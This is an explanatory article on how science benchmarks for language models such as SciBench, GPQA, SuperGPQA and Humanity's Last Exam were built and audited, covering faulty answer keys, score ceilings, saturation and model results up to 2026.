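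Some of the movement may be mislabelling. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of chain of thought with a problem that asks for the de Broglie wavelength of an electron moving at 1% of the speed of light. The wavelength is Planck's constant divided by the electron's momentum, which gives 243 picometres. Without chain of thought, GPT-3.5 used the right formula but miscalculated and got 3.31. With chain of thought, it used the relativistic formula for momentum and got 8.09. The classifier labelled this a failure of causal reasoning, because relativity is unnecessary at that speed. But the relativistic formula changes the momentum by only 0.005%. GPT-3.5's momentum was 30 times too large because it multiplied wrongly, so both errors were calculation errors.

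Human annotators checked 151 of the labels and agreed with 123, or 81%. Many of the categories, such as causal reasoning, logical reasoning and problem deduction, are also hard to tell apart. The fall in calculation errors is too large for these problems to explain, but the rises in the other categories are less certain.

Using Python also cut calculation mistakes from 14.5% of GPT-3.5's errors to 6.2%, but some solutions now failed because the code was wrong. Faulty code was a bigger problem with Wolfram Language, a programming language for mathematics, where it accounted for 46.9% of the errors. Many of these errors broke simple rules of the language, such as putting an underscore in a variable name or using the reserved letter E as a variable.

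### Reasoning models on the same physics problems

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have since scored much higher. Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on the 193 text problems from SciBench's three physics textbooks. It averaged 75.9% with no solved examples and 81.3% with three. On the introductory textbook, *Fundamentals of Physics*, it scored 88.7% with no examples and 93.0% with three.

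Dan and colleagues describe the first average as nearly double GPT-4-Turbo's 43.9%, but they took GPT-4-Turbo's scores from the wrong columns of the SciBench results. Its scores on the three textbooks average 29.1%, so DeepSeek-R1's average is more than two and a half times as high. Their scores for thermodynamics and classical dynamics may also be swapped. They report 84.8% for classical dynamics with solved examples, which isn't a possible score on its 56 problems but matches 56 correct out of the 66 thermodynamics problems. A swap wouldn't affect the averages.

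They also sorted the errors into SciBench's skill categories. DeepSeek-R1 made 6 calculation errors and 7 errors in breaking down the problem, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company, made 17 and 36. So most of the gain came from breaking problems down correctly, though the labels come from the same kind of automatic classifier.

DeepSeek-R1 and one of its smaller relatives tended to keep the letters in their equations until the last step, especially in the solutions they got right, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly put numbers in from the start. Keeping the letters can help, as in the Planck problem, where a solver who does so sees the constants cancel and is left with one exponential instead of two outputs that differ by 15 orders of magnitude. Dan and colleagues show only that the habit is correlated with correct answers, and better models may simply do this more often.

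### Physics from PhD exams in 2026

SciBench is no longer hard enough to test the strongest models, and newer benchmarks take their problems from later in a physicist's training. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from the qualifying exams that physics students traditionally have to pass before starting PhD research. The 2026 revision has 1,034 problems from six fields, including optics and quantum mechanics, and tests 53 models.

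Of the reference answers, 31% are numbers, most are formulas, and a few are short statements. One problem asks about a spherical capacitor whose two halves contain different insulating materials, and its last answer is C = 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a). String matching could mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote the formula in a different order. Zhao and colleagues instead use a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to judge whether each answer is equivalent to the reference. Numbers have to be within 1% of the reference or match it when rounded to the same precision.

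Problems have 2.5 answers on average, and the main score is strict accuracy, the share of problems on which every answer is right. The capacitor problem has four reference answers, so a model that gets only three right receives no credit for it. The table gives strict accuracy on the 602 test problems without figures, alongside the share of individual answers that were right.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Individual answers right |
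|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open weights) | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 61.5% | 74.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B-Instruct (open weights, best non-reasoning model) | 32.4% | 51.0% |

The top five models are too close to rank. Zhao and colleagues estimate the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B at 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to download and run on modest hardware, and its closest predecessor by size, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 19.4%. Reasoning models averaged 59.6%, and other models 14.8%.

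The scores depend heavily on how the team cleaned the problems. The main audit corrected a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems, almost a quarter. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did the checking, and two of those models are in the table. Each correction needed an independent derivation and a second verifier, but a mistake shared by the OpenAI models could still have ended up in the answer key. Open models that took no part in the audit score nearly as high, so any advantage from shared mistakes is probably small.

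After the test, Zhao and colleagues reviewed the problems that all five leading models had missed and removed 75 with confirmed defects, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous questions. Removing faulty problems is right, but this review could only raise the leaders' scores. If the 75 problems had counted as misses, GPT-6 Astra's score would be roughly 6 points lower. The review also couldn't find faulty problems on which one of the five happened to match the reference answer.

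The team also looked at where Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model that scored 75.1%, went wrong. They examined 173 of its wrong answers:

- 23% used the wrong law or left out an effect that changes the answer.
- 20% misread a figure.
- 16% were mistakes in the algebra or arithmetic.
- 16% had the right physics but gave the answer in an unacceptable form, such as two conflicting values.
- Most of the rest made an unjustified assumption or misunderstood the question.

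One of the unjustified assumptions involved the frequency seen by an observer moving past a light source. The model produced the relativistic formula but left out the relativistic factor, which the reference includes, on the assumption that the problem came from an early textbook chapter. The same assumption would have earned the point on the SciBench electron problem.

### What a textbook problem leaves out

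To solve a textbook problem, a model has to choose a law, set up the equations and calculate. But the problem often does part of the work. One SciBench problem asks for the pressure of 92.4 kilograms of nitrogen at 500 K in a container of one cubic metre. It tells the solver to use the van der Waals equation, a correction to the ideal gas law, and supplies the constants a and b for nitrogen:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

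Here n is the number of moles, about 3,300, and R is the gas constant. The two terms are 155 and 15 atmospheres, so the pressure is the difference, 140 atmospheres. The solver doesn't have to choose the law or find any data. The only difficulty beyond the arithmetic is that the problem also gives the gas's starting temperature and pressure, which aren't needed.

A working scientist usually has to decide which effects matter and find the missing numbers. For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2025) wrote 105 new problems, some of which leave these steps to the solver, and tried them on GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. One asks for the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from the star Vega, which requires looking up the distances and directions of Sirius and Vega and doing three-dimensional geometry. The answer is 5.6 degrees. GPT-4 with Wolfram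 Alpha, a computational search engine, answered 0.005 degrees, and GPT-4 with a Python tool replied that the angle depends on the time of year.

On the 32 problems of this kind, which need little more than first-year science, the two set-ups scored 8.25 and 10 points. Davis and Aaronson warn that their problem sets are too small and haphazard for firm conclusions, and the models are now three years old. Still, GPT-4 did best when a single formula was enough and often failed when it had to combine several different calculations.

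## Questions written and checked by specialists: GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. They paid specialists in physics, chemistry and biology to write new four-option questions, then paid other specialists and skilled people from outside the field to answer them. "Google-proof" means that someone without training in the subject should get the question wrong even with a search engine. The team made the benchmark to study how people can check answers they could not have worked out themselves.

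Unlike SciBench's textbook problems, a newly written question has no solution online until the benchmark is posted. But no class has tried it, so the benchmark's builders have to find its mistakes themselves.

### How a question was made

Rein describes the process in an essay on the website of New York University (NYU), which he wrote after people on Twitter complained about a mistake in one of GPQA's physics questions. The question is about a depolarizing channel, a mathematical description of noise that pushes a quantum system towards complete randomness. Such a channel turns a state ρ into a new state

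E(ρ) = A₀ρA₀† + A₁ρA₁† + A₂ρA₂† + A₃ρA₃†

The matrices A₀ to A₃ are called Kraus operators, and the dagger marks a matrix's conjugate transpose. The question lists the operators and asks for the correct expression for E(ρ).

Each writer supplied a question, its options and an explanation of the right answer. A second specialist in the same subject then tried to answer it. On the channel question, this specialist answered incorrectly and afterwards blamed a "careless mistake" rather than the question. The specialist added that a solver could skip the calculation and eliminate options that fail certain general conditions.

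The team allowed one round of revision, after this first check. Another specialist then tried the question and found a fault in its wording. The question refers to the Kraus operators of a state, but only channels have Kraus operators. The specialist wrote a corrected version, but the round of revision was over, so the faulty wording stayed.

Rein also writes that A₀ has a wrong coefficient and should contain √(3/4 − 3p/4) instead of √(1 − 3p/4), where p is the strength of the noise. This correction may be a mistake. In the textbook version of the channel for a single quantum bit, the coefficients are √(1 − 3p/4) once and √(p/4) three times, and their squares add up to 1, as they must. Either the question defines the channel in an unusual way or the original coefficient was right. A physicist who wrote to Rein after the release could still identify the marked answer from general properties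 that any channel must have.

Finally, three non-specialists tried each question with unrestricted web access. The team offered them large bonuses for correct answers. From the New World, a newsletter that criticises how AI companies use GPQA, describes the non-specialists as PhD candidates in other fields.

The whole project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary, and the average pay was almost $100 an hour. Rein gives this rough breakdown of the time per question:

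| Step | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Specialist check | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Non-specialist attempt | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| All steps | 6 | | 120 |

Two hours at $100 an hour is $200 a question, or about $109,000 for the 546 questions collected, close to the reported total. Half of that time went to people the team expected to fail. They actually spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, which Rein attributes to the bonuses and their own interest. The reported total works out to about $600 for each Diamond question.

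More checking would have caught more mistakes, but Rein estimates that it could have raised the cost to the high six or even seven figures. Recruiting was also hard. Most of the people who know a subject best already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so a project like this depends on their interest in testing AI.

### Three nested sets and the Diamond rule

The 546 questions form the extended set. Filtering cut it to a main set of 448, and stricter filtering cut that to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

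According to Rein, a question meets the specialists' part of the Diamond rule if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule also requires that at most one of the three non-specialists answered correctly.

Later papers tend to leave out the exception for demonstrable mistakes. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that both specialists answered every Diamond question correctly, and so does *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refers to two experts "involved in question writing" who agree on the answer, without distinguishing writing a question from checking it.

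The exception covers a large part of the set. Balachandran and colleagues also report that specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond, and if both had answered every question correctly, that figure would be 100%. Suppose it averages the two specialists' answers to each question. There are then 396 answers, of which 322 were right. If a is the number of questions that both got right and b the number that only one got right,

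a + b = 198 and 2a + b = 322

so a = 124 and b = 74. More than a third of Diamond therefore got in through the exception. On those 74 questions one specialist gave a wrong answer, and the team decided that the specialist was at fault and not the question.

### What people scored

On the extended set, specialists gave the marked answer 65% of the time. The remaining 35% is a mixture of faulty questions and specialists' own mistakes. Rein's team read through all the specialists' responses and found that in a quarter of these cases the specialist said or described how they had gone wrong, like the one who tried the channel question. The team counted those cases as agreement:

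0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.74

This 74% is the corrected expert agreement rate. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe it as the score after discounting questions the experts identified as flawed, but the flaws the experts identified were in their own answers.

The corrected figure of 74% could be too low, because some specialists probably made mistakes that they didn't notice or mention. It could also be too high, because others may have deferred too readily to the writer's answer on faulty questions.

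Non-specialists scored 34%, which is 9 points above chance and corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers after correcting for blind guessing. They were well educated and had a search engine, more than half an hour per question and money at stake, so the label "Google-proof" seems fair for the search tools of 2023.

Both scores belong to the extended set, but the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, attributes them to Diamond. Diamond's selection rule limits the human scores in advance. A question is included only if at least one of its two specialists and at most one of its three non-specialists answered correctly, so specialists cannot score below 50% and non-specialists cannot score above 33%. OpenBookQA's human score has the same problem.

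A new group of specialists gives a better baseline for Diamond. In 2024, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article that Human Progress quotes. That is 11 or 12 points below the original specialists' 81.3%, a drop one would expect without the selection effect. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI announcement that mentions these tests, does not report how many people took part, how long they had or whether they could use the web.

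### The expert agreement rate as a ceiling

The people who complained about the channel question took it as a reason to distrust the whole benchmark. Rein replied that the benchmark certainly contained more mistakes but was still useful. His argument assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to give the marked answers to the faulty ones. If so, a model that improves from 40% to 60% on the extended set is getting better at science. Once it passes 74%, it can gain only on questions whose answers specialists dispute, and many of these may be faulty.

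Rein treats the expert agreement rate as a ceiling on meaningful scores. Mistakes in a benchmark lower that ceiling, but comparisons between models that score below it remain valid. He worries more about whether a benchmark measures the right thing, and he thinks questions scraped from the internet or generated by models often achieve high agreement at the expense of measuring the right thing.

If all the disputed questions in GPQA are faulty, a model that knows the science perfectly but has no insight into the writers' mistakes would score somewhere between 74% and 80%. It would score about 80% (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.25) if it correctly answered the 74% of questions that are sound and guessed blindly on the rest. It would score lower if some faulty questions have a correct option that the writer failed to mark, because it would choose that option and lose the point.

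A model can score higher than that by predicting the mistakes. Some, such as common misconceptions and obvious typing errors, are predictable. An example from outside GPQA is SciBench's electron problem, where a model is marked right only if it ignores relativity. Rein thinks that anticipating other people's mistakes is a valuable skill and that scores above the ceiling can still rank models by it. But it is a different skill from physics, and a reader who sees a score rise from 85% to 90% on the extended set cannot tell which of the two has improved.

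Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in Diamond are sound. A faulty question gets in only if a specialist gives the answer marked correct for the wrong reason. He guesses that this is rare but has no measurement to support it.

A rough calculation supports his guess. In the worst case, 26% of the extended set is faulty. If specialists match the marked answer to a faulty question only by a one-in-four guess, they must be right on about 79% of the sound questions to reach 65% overall. Both specialists would then match the marked answer on sound questions making up 0.74 × 0.79², or about 46%, of the extended set, and on faulty questions making up 0.26 × 0.25², or about 1.6%. About 3% of the questions that both got right would therefore be faulty.

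The true share of faulty questions in Diamond could well be higher. Specialists may share the writer's misconception and so match a wrong answer key more often than they would by guessing. The 74 questions that only one specialist answered correctly have weaker support. The filter that removes questions non-specialists can answer is also more likely to keep faulty ones, since searching the web won't lead anyone to a wrong answer key.

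### Flawed questions in Diamond

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) checked Diamond while turning it into material for research on how people can supervise AI systems. They hired 20 specialists, 17 with PhDs in relevant fields, to review a step-by-step solution to every question. The specialists disagreed with the question's author on seven of the 198 questions (3.5%). For several of these, one of the original checkers had already expressed doubt.

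This is probably an underestimate. Rein's specialists had to answer the questions themselves, whereas those hired by Recchia and colleagues read a solution that GPT-4 had drafted from the question writer's explanation. Agreeing with a written solution is easier than reaching the same answer alone. In three of the 191 remaining cases, the reviewer confirmed only that the redrafting had added no new errors and did not judge the answer itself.

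*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies a statistical method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, with language models as the test-takers. A question looks suspicious if weak models answer it almost at random while strong models agree on an option other than the one marked correct. Of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis, six (3.6%) show this pattern strongly enough for the method to flag them, slightly below the 4.6% rate across all 19,164 questions in the study.

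The six are only suspected errors. The paper treats Diamond's answer key as correct and suggests that these wrong options attract people who half understand the subject, as intended. That may be right for some of them. In one, however, the strong models prefer the option of analysing all the forms of a molecule but prioritising those most likely to be biologically active. This sounds like a matter of laboratory judgement, on which good chemists might differ.

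If seven of Diamond's 198 questions are faulty and the rest are sound, the ceiling is 191 correct answers, or 96.5%. That figure is uncertain because reviews can miss errors. The first reviews of FrontierMath missed most of its errors.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. Corrected for guessing, that score corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers, which is more than the non-specialists with search engines knew but far less than the specialists did.

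At first, scores rose mainly with the size of the training run. Epoch AI compared accuracy on Diamond with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations scored close to chance or below it. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 39% to the mid-90s would have taken almost five tenfold increases.

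The rise in GPQA scores took less than three years, and much of it came at once in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that scored 77.3%. The company's standard model, GPT-4o, scored 50.6%.

| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
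| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

These scores come from different test set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

OpenAI described o1 as the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. The model led the PhD holders OpenAI had recruited by about 8 points. For scores in this range on 198 questions, the gap would have to be almost 9 points to rule out chance from the totals alone. The model still scored below the original specialists' 81.3%, and OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect. By late 2025, GPT-5.2 was ahead of both groups.

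OpenAI also scored each model on its most common answer to each question over 64 attempts. This raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points but o1's by only 0.7. Voting this way helps when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, so o1 must have repeated most of its remaining errors across attempts.

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is practically the same as the 96.5% ceiling. The score can't show whether the model answered every sound question correctly or missed a few and matched the key on a few faulty ones. Extra effort also barely changes the score, as the same model scored 96.1% at its maximum reasoning setting. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but called it clearly saturated.

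### Physics, chemistry and biology

Diamond has 86 physics questions, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. A single score therefore mostly reflects physics and chemistry, and the move to reasoning models affected the subjects very differently. These are OpenAI's figures from 2024, with one answer per question:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Extra questions right, o1 over GPT-4o |
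|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | about 29 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | about 23 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | about 1 |

GPT-4o was no better at physics than at biology. Reasoning training then removed about four fifths of the errors in physics, two fifths in chemistry and one fifth in biology. Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research found a similar pattern in reasoning models from several companies. All the models scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology.

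Their explanation is that many of the physics problems consist of several fairly simple mathematical steps, and a model that writes these out and checks them makes fewer mistakes. Chemistry and biology questions seem to depend more on knowledge, or on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction. If a model doesn't know how a particular reagent behaves, longer reasoning won't supply that knowledge. The reasoning models wrote their longest solutions for chemistry, which Balachandran and colleagues read as a sign that the models were struggling.

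Biology has only 19 questions, so its scores are too noisy to be very informative. Each question is worth 5.3 points, and the standard error of a score near 70% is about 10 points. In OpenAI's majority-vote results, o1 scored 68.4% in biology and its predecessor o1-preview scored 73.7%, a difference of one question.

The gap between subjects has since nearly closed. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, which means it gets about seven questions wrong. Even if all seven were in chemistry, it would score about 92% there. By comparison, o1 scored 28 points lower in chemistry than in physics.

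### Retrieval or reasoning

Testers disagree about what GPQA Diamond measures. Vals AI describes the questions as requiring "deep reasoning", while Google DeepMind's page on its *Gemma 4* family of open models labels the benchmark "Scientific knowledge".

The newsletter From the New World says GPQA tests knowledge rather than reasoning, and criticizes companies, particularly Anthropic, for presenting it as a reasoning benchmark. GPQA's builders kept questions that skilled people from other fields could not answer. The newsletter argues that if these people can reason well and still fail, they must lack highly specific expertise. On this view, models' GPQA results show that they retrieve information better than search engines do, which is useful but not evidence of above-human reasoning.

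The selection rule does favour specialised knowledge, and the biology results fit the argument. But the non-specialists had the whole web and took more than half an hour per question. If the questions needed only obscure facts, many of these people should have found them. They also lacked the ability to recognise which facts matter and combine them, a kind of reasoning that takes years of training in the subject.

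One question, whose answer is 16, requires a solver to know the chemistry and then count carefully. In a comment on the newsletter, a reader with a PhD in organic chemistry suspected that most organic chemists would not reach that number without writing out all the possibilities, and perhaps not even then. The reader also suspected that some would not see why there are four dienes (molecules with two double bonds) when the starting material has only three isomers.

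The jump from GPT-4o to o1 is better evidence. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training in reasoning, and the gain was largest in physics, where the questions contain the most mathematics. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that the ability was already within reach of ordinary models, because GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model when they gave it five attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. This test is far too easy to pass on four-option questions, because five random guesses would include the right answer on 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of them, about as many as GPT-4o solved.

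Google DeepMind's figures for Gemma show both influences. The Gemma 4 models all reason before answering, and their scores rise with size, from 43.4% for the smallest, E2B, to 84.3% for the largest, which has 31 billion parameters. This fits the view that GPQA tests knowledge, since larger models can store more facts, although they also tend to reason better. The earlier Gemma 3 is nearly as big as the largest Gemma 4, with 27 billion parameters, but it scored 42.4%, about the same as E2B, which can run offline on small devices.

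## Harder successors to GPQA

By autumn 2026 the best scores on GPQA Diamond had reached its estimated ceiling, so a better model had almost nothing left to gain.

Newer tests change different parts of GPQA's design. SuperGPQA covers many more subjects than GPQA. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. TPBench and CritPt pose physics problems whose answers can't be looked up. The most recent tests give models research tasks instead of exam questions.

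### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues looked for what saturated benchmarks have in common. They recorded 14 properties for each of their 60 benchmarks, including age, size, answer format, who wrote the items and whether the test data is public. Age and size predicted saturation best. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant.

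The study found that keeping test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks had saturated, so even if privacy had no effect, there was about a 7% chance that none of the four would have saturated. The study therefore had almost no chance of detecting a benefit from privacy. Its advice not to rely on privacy alone is still sensible, because developers can tune a model to the style of a hidden test without seeing its questions.

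The 31 benchmarks with an open response format also saturated about as much as the 28 with a closed format such as multiple choice. These groups are large enough to take the result more seriously.

Benchmarks built by experts held up better than others of a similar age. This is encouraging for GPQA's method, but GPQA still saturated within three years, probably in part because it is so small.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. By October 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, along with SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, and the original versions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. The index now uses nine tests. None is listed as multiple choice, and six let the model use tools. Science makes up 25% of the score, with 15% for Terminal-Bench-Science and 10% for the harder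 problems in CritPt v2. HLE-Diamond, a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for another 10% under general ability.

### More subjects and more options: SuperGPQA

*SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P and partners including ByteDance, has 26,529 multiple-choice items across 285 graduate-level subfields, with at least 50 items in each. It includes subjects that most benchmarks omit, such as agriculture and light industry. Science, engineering and medicine account for 77% of the items, while sociology has only 143 items.

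SuperGPQA questions have 9.67 options on average, so random guessing scores about 10%, compared with 25% on GPQA. After correcting for blind guessing, a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers on SuperGPQA and about 47% on GPQA.

SuperGPQA's team collected existing questions instead of paying for new ones as GPQA's team had. PhD holders and PhD students chose the sources, preferably worked examples in textbooks. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated the questions into English, turned calculation problems into multiple-choice items and wrote the wrong options. Several language models answered the questions, and specialists spent more than half an hour on each item that looked suspicious. Finally, the team removed questions that were easy for the models.

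The students had originally chosen the sources too, but the specialists judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and much of the early budget was wasted. Exercise websites were a particular problem because their answers were often wrong, even when labelled as verified. GPT-4o, o1-mini and a Gemini model frequently gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning, probably because they had trained on those pages. The team concluded that when several models choose the same wrong option, someone should check the question.

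This kind of contamination is a bigger risk for SuperGPQA than for GPQA because most of SuperGPQA's questions existed in some form before the benchmark did.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best score in the original tests in early 2025, with 61.82%. The test has so many items that the standard error is only 0.3 points. The team also sorted the items by difficulty. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model, scored 44.82% on the easy items and 19.97% on the hard ones, while DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 63.59% to 56.87%.

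Later in 2025, *HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 SuperGPQA questions from six subjects, including physics and biology, as its easiest level. The best model scored 69%. The mix of subjects is different, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure progress, but they suggest that models still had plenty of room to improve on SuperGPQA when their scores on GPQA Diamond were nearing the maximum.

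A high score on SuperGPQA would be evidence of graduate-level knowledge across engineering, medicine, law and many other fields that GPQA leaves out. It would be weaker evidence about any one subfield, because a subfield has 93 items on average, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Questions that models had failed: Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) to be difficult. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and its organisers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI also keep a private set. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author.

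One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another shows a three-step chemical reaction and asks for the type of each step. About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, as these do, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guessing would score less than 5%.

#### How the filter works

The submission system tested each question on several leading models of 2024 before human review. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

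The filter removes easy questions, but it lets through almost every question with a wrong reference answer, because a model that solves the question correctly doesn't match the reference. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of them passed, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, but any filter that keeps one question in five can multiply the share of bad ones by up to five.

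Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then had to catch the errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA's checkers had to answer each question themselves before they saw the writer's answer, which is a much stronger test.

The filter also distorts the first scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but the questions had been selected partly because these models failed them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small gains near zero.

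#### What the audits found

Before the release, the organisers had experts check a random sample of 200 questions, removed or revised the kinds of question that proved problematic, and then had another 200 checked. The experts still disagreed with the reference answer on an estimated 15.4% of questions. With a sample of 200, the true figure could be from about 10% to 20%.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, concluded from published research that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%.

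Most of the gap seems to come from how the two groups counted. The organisers had several experts review each question and let its author reply. Their figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter procedure by citing cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They also say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which nobody can check in the literature. That may be a fair defence of the answers, but it weakens the benchmark's promise that they are easy to verify.

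Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team, from Alibaba and its Qwen model group, used outside specialists, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by its own experts. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689, often because they needed rare expertise or depended on unstated assumptions.

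More than 668 questions were sound, because many revisions touched only the written explanation, which has no effect on scoring. The scores give a better estimate of how many questions had serious problems. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 points on the questions whose text or answer changed and 7.78 points on the whole set. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the set. The other models' scores mostly give the same figure.

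Two examples show the kind of error involved:

- A physics question concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the positively charged gap it has left behind. The original solution confused three different energies and got a negative value for the Rydberg energy, which sets the strength of the binding. In the corrected version the lowest state has a binding energy of 2 eV. This fits the formula for a flat material, in which state n has a binding energy of Ry/(n − ½)². The Rydberg energy Ry is then 0.5 eV, and the third state has 0.5/2.5² = 0.08 eV.
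- A computer science question asks how often a model accepts text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The acceptance rule compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each word, so the answer is always. The original key said less than always, because different hardware operations round numbers differently.

A model that worked out either answer correctly would have failed the question and helped it through the filter.

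This table gives the accuracy of seven models on the text-only questions. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the changed questions make up 26% of the set.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
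| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

After the corrections, every model did better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones, by 19 points in Grok's case. Many of the faulty questions may never have been very hard and may have got through the filter because of their errors. Zhai and colleagues also used models to check answers and suggest repairs, so some corrections may have moved towards the answers models tend to give, which could also explain the gap. Their own experts made the final decisions, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

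The corrections did not change the order of the models. This supports Rein's argument that mistakes in a benchmark lower the highest achievable score but leave comparisons below it intact. The gaps did narrow, however, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The corrections also reduced the overconfidence that HLE seemed to show. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, and found that models were often sure of wrong answers. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been marked wrong.

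#### Scores in 2026, and HLE-Diamond

Phan and colleagues thought in January 2025 that models might pass 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* by the end of that year. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' page for the benchmark had Claude Fable 5 in first place with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. A gap of 0.6 points on 2,500 questions is well within the margin of error.

There is less room for improvement above 55.5% than there appears to be. If 15% to 26% of the questions have problems that affect the score, a model that knew every answer would get around 74% to 85% on the original set, plus whatever it gained by matching incorrect reference answers.

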